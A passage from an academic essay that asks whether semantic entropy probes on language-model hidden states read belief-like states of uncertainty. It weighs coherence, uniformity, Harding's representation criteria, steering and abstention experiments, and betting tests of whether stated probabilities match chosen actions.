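The earlier questions about Australia's capital and the first nuclear submarine had semantic entropies of 0.90 and 0.50 nats. If asking both at once doesn't change the answers to either, their joint entropy should be between 0.90 and 1.40 nats. A probe that estimates entropy in nats could violate this rule. Kossen and colleagues' probes output only the probability that entropy exceeds a threshold, so the rule barely constrains them.

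A probe for the whole distribution of answers would allow much stronger tests. Dong and colleagues' predictor is a step towards one, because it estimates the probability of a particular meaning. A full-distribution probe might return 0.6 for Canberra, 0.3 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne on the question about Australia. Researchers could then check whether the probabilities of competing answers add up to no more than 1, and whether "a city in New South Wales" gets at least as much as Sydney. They could also check whether Canberra gets about the same value when the question is whether Canberra is the capital.

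Some of this coherence would come from the labels. Shares of a sample always add up to 1, so the outputs of a probe that reproduces them well will nearly add up to 1 too. Coherence between different questions is more informative, because counting samples does not guarantee it. Even that would not be enough, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a probe could find a coherent structure other than the model's beliefs, such as what most Westerners believe.

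Perfect coherence would also be too strict a condition, since people don't meet it either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in the probabilities it derived from probes on true, false and indeterminate statements. It treats these probabilities as estimates of how strongly the hidden states support a claim, not as direct observations of a credence, and the departures from coherence as something to study. That seems the right way to interpret a probe for answer distributions as well.

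### The same probe for every subject

Uniformity requires that one way of decoding the state work across subjects. This requirement is partly practical, because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the truth, so they need a probe that works outside its training data. For truth probes, Herrmann and Levinstein mention some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was different for affirmative and negated sentences.

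Semantic entropy probes partly meet the condition. They detected errors on new question sets better than accuracy probes did. But the best layers differed between short and sentence-length answers, and G. and Lindsey found almost unrelated directions for next-token entropy in chat and in other text. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a state that moves between layers if a theory predicted where to find it, but Kossen and colleagues found their best layers by comparing results.

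Kossen and colleagues suggest training on far more data, including questions written by another language model. This would probably make the probes more useful, but it would not necessarily provide better evidence of uniformity, because a probe trained on every subject could learn a different cue for each. A test of uniformity has to use a subject that was absent from training.

### Information and use

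Herrmann and Levinstein's last condition is that the model tend to use the state as one uses a belief. Suppose researchers reverse the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. If the model then advises someone to take a newspaper out into the rain, the state probably functioned as a belief. They concede that such tests are difficult in general, because nobody has a good overall account of how a model turns its beliefs into text. A deceptive model would use a true belief quite differently from an informative one.

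Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a more exact procedure. On this account, a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the state could in principle misrepresent the property. Information is the easiest to establish. It is the amount by which knowing the hidden state *h* reduces uncertainty about the property *Z*, and a probe's average loss *L* on new cases (here the mean of −log of the probability it gave to the correct label) sets a lower bound:

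$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \;\geq\; H(Z) - L$$

If half the questions have high semantic entropy, *H*(*Z*) is 0.69 nats. A probe with an average loss of 0.45 nats would show that the hidden state carries at least 0.24 nats of information about whether the entropy is high. Semantic entropy probes meet this condition, since they predict the labels of new questions well above chance.

To test whether a system uses information about a property, Harding would remove that information, leave the rest alone, and see whether the system does its task worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after a singular subject. Without information about grammatical number, it should give them roughly equal probabilities. If it switched to "was" instead, the intervention must have changed something else.

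For semantic entropy, the task could be deciding when to answer. A model might decline 60% of high-entropy questions and 10% of low-entropy ones, with equal numbers of each. If it uses the information the probe detects, removing that information should bring the two rates together, perhaps at 35%. Steering that raised the rates to 80% and 30% would be weaker evidence that the model uses this information, because the model would decline more often overall but the gap between the rates would stay the same.

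It is hard to change the probed information without changing other information, because the same hidden state also carries the topic and probably the likely answer. Harding proposes training probes for these other properties and checking that the intervention barely changes their outputs. The steering results so far are therefore only suggestive on this condition. They show that changing hidden states can affect semantic entropy or abstention, but not that the model bases its decisions on the particular information a semantic entropy probe reads.

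*Representation in large language models* argues that Herrmann and Levinstein's condition should be made more precise in a similar way. The state should help cause behaviour related to what it represents, and that behaviour should persist when circumstances change slightly. If the state represents the spread of the model's answers, the relevant behaviour would be hedging, declining to answer or looking for more evidence, not the variation in the answers.

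### Could the state be wrong?

Harding includes misrepresentation because representations should explain a system's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. A model that did not represent parts of speech could not confuse a noun with a verb.

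Herrmann and Levinstein think this condition adds nothing to theirs, since any state that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* rejects it because an inaccurate representation need not cause failure. For example, a map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly still works for a driver who uses only highways. The condition is still useful for semantic entropy probes, because applying it requires saying what the state would be wrong about.

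Suppose a probe at the last prompt token reports high entropy, but ten sampled answers all agree. The sample may simply be too small, as in the earlier example of a model with a 90/10 split. A hundred answers from that model would all agree only about once in 38,000 attempts. If a hundred answers do agree, there are three possibilities:

- The probe is wrong. It has responded to a cue such as an obscure name, and the model contains no false estimate of anything.
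- The state is wrong. Later layers treat the question as one on which the answers will vary, for instance by hedging, although the answers are consistent.
- Neither is wrong, but the label is a poor standard. The model has little evidence and a strong habit of giving one answer, and the state reflects the lack of evidence.

The label can't show whether the probe is wrong, the state misrepresents the spread of the model's answers, or the state tracks something else, because researchers trained the probe to match that label. Harding's test is to correct the state, here by changing it until several good probes all predict low entropy, while leaving other information alone. If the model's behaviour stays the same, the fault was probably in the probe. If the model stops hedging on right answers, the state had misrepresented the spread. If the model instead gives a wrong answer that it used to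 withhold, the change has made it worse, and the state was more likely tracking the model's ignorance or unreliability than the spread.

A state that directly produces the spread of answers could hardly misrepresent it. If a model's support is divided between Canberra and Sydney, and sampling just draws from that division, the samples will match the state, even if the state is wrong about Australia's capital. A state can misrepresent the spread only if it is at least partly separate from the process that generates the answers.

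### Three readings and what they predict

A successful probe has three plausible interpretations. The state it detects may be uncertainty about the answer, with the model's support divided among several candidates (a first-order state). It may be an assessment of the model's own reliability, separate from its support for any candidate (a second-order state). Or it may be a by-product of computing the next token, which a probe can use to predict the spread of answers even though it does not function as uncertainty in the model. The table lists what each interpretation predicts.

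| Test | Uncertainty about the answer | Assessment of reliability | By-product of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards low entropy | Answers agree more, and the model declines less often | The model declines less often, but its answers vary as much when it has to give one | The first token becomes more predictable, with no separate effect on declining |
| The model learns the answer | The probe's score falls | The score falls if the assessment keeps up with the learning | The score falls as the first token becomes more predictable |
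| The prompt announces a lower temperature | No change in support for each candidate | Expected reliability rises | No change except through the wording |
| A risky bet on the answer | The choice depends on support for the leading candidate | The choice depends on the expected chance of being right | No particular link to the choice |

The steering results so far are consistent with more than one interpretation. Changing a few neurons altered semantic entropy, and steering Gemma 3 27B altered how often it declined to answer, but these were different interventions in different studies. A better experiment would steer along the direction of one semantic entropy probe and measure both outcomes, using a prompt that requires an answer when measuring semantic entropy.

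There is some evidence that models assess their reliability using more than the probabilities of their answers. Kumaran and colleagues showed four models the multiple-choice option they had picked and had them rate their confidence in a separate run. In all four, the rating helped predict whether the model would later decline the question, even after controlling for the probability of its answer. Yet the rating was worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both results are what one would expect if declining depends partly on a self-assessment that is not especially accurate. However, the models had seen their own answers when they gave the ratings, so the results do not show that a probe can read such an assessment before the model answers.

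Han and colleagues' study of probes on written reasoning supports the by-product reading. In Qwen3.5-4B, their probe identified the candidate that the model was about to mention in 91% of cases at layer 20 of 32, so a probe's success in an intermediate layer can still reflect information about the next word. The probe's accuracy on the final answer stayed close to chance at every layer they tested. When the researchers planted an artificial signal for the final answer in the hidden states, the probe detected it at a tenth of full strength, so the near-chance result was not simply due to a weak probe.

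The best evidence against the by-product reading is still that probes can predict semantic entropy before the model begins a sentence-length answer, whose first token often carries little information about the content.

All three readings predict that the score will fall when the model learns the answer, so Kossen and colleagues' experiment with added passages does little to separate them. Warning the model in the prompt that it has often been wrong on the topic, without giving any information about the answer, might work better. An assessment of reliability should change in response, but a by-product need not. Uncertainty about the answer might change too, since a reasonable person who learns that they are unreliable becomes less sure of their answer.

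Researchers can also use new information to test whether the state changes by the right amount. If the prompt rules out Melbourne, the standard Bayesian rule raises Canberra's share from 0.6 to 0.67 and Sydney's from 0.3 to 0.33, which lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.64 nats. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief-like states must follow such rules over time, but they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation.

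Changing only the temperature setting leaves the probed state as it was, but telling the model about the setting is a different matter. Assume that the shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the model's credences and are well calibrated. At a temperature near zero it always answers Canberra and has a 60% chance of being right. At temperature 1 it draws its answer at random, and its chance of being right is

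$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$$

A model that assessed the reliability of its coming answer should therefore be more confident when the prompt gives a temperature near zero, but its credence in Canberra should stay at 0.6. Finding no change would prove little, because the model might also fail to use the stated temperature.

### Betting on the answer

A bet tests whether the state guides action. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining scores zero. If the model's credence in its answer is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. If the share of samples that give an answer is the model's credence in it, the model should answer when ten samples split 8, 1, 1 and decline when they split 7, 3. But semantic entropy is higher for the 8, 1, 1 split, so a model guided by it would be more likely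 to decline the first question, which it should answer, than the second.

The difficulty Herrmann and Levinstein raise is that a model may not care about points. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, get around this by making no specific assumption about what the model values. They ask a model for a probability, such as the chance that a patient has a disease, and in a separate conversation ask it to choose an action. If the stated probability *p* captures all the relevant information behind the choice, then the action *a* should carry no further information about the true state θ:

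$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

The choices should also shift consistently as *p* rises. Both tests are necessary, because a model that acted at random and reported random numbers would pass the first. In four medical settings, the models' actions revealed information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities did not, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

The method works for probabilities from any source, so a probe that estimates the probability of the leading answer could supply them. Suppose such a probe gives 0.7 for a set of questions, and the model answers half of them and declines the rest. If the model is right on 85% of the questions it answered, but on only 55% of the declined ones when it is required to answer them, then which questions it declines depends on information that the probe missed.

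Yamin and colleagues are wary of probes because the labels usually bring in information from outside the model. Kossen and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using labels based on the model's own samples.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) makes a strong case from behaviour alone for attributing beliefs to language models. It tested a range of models on kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and forecasting the results of social science experiments. It concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do in such settings. The paper infers beliefs from responses to different prompts, so a model could have beliefs in this sense even if a semantic entropy probe detects none of them.
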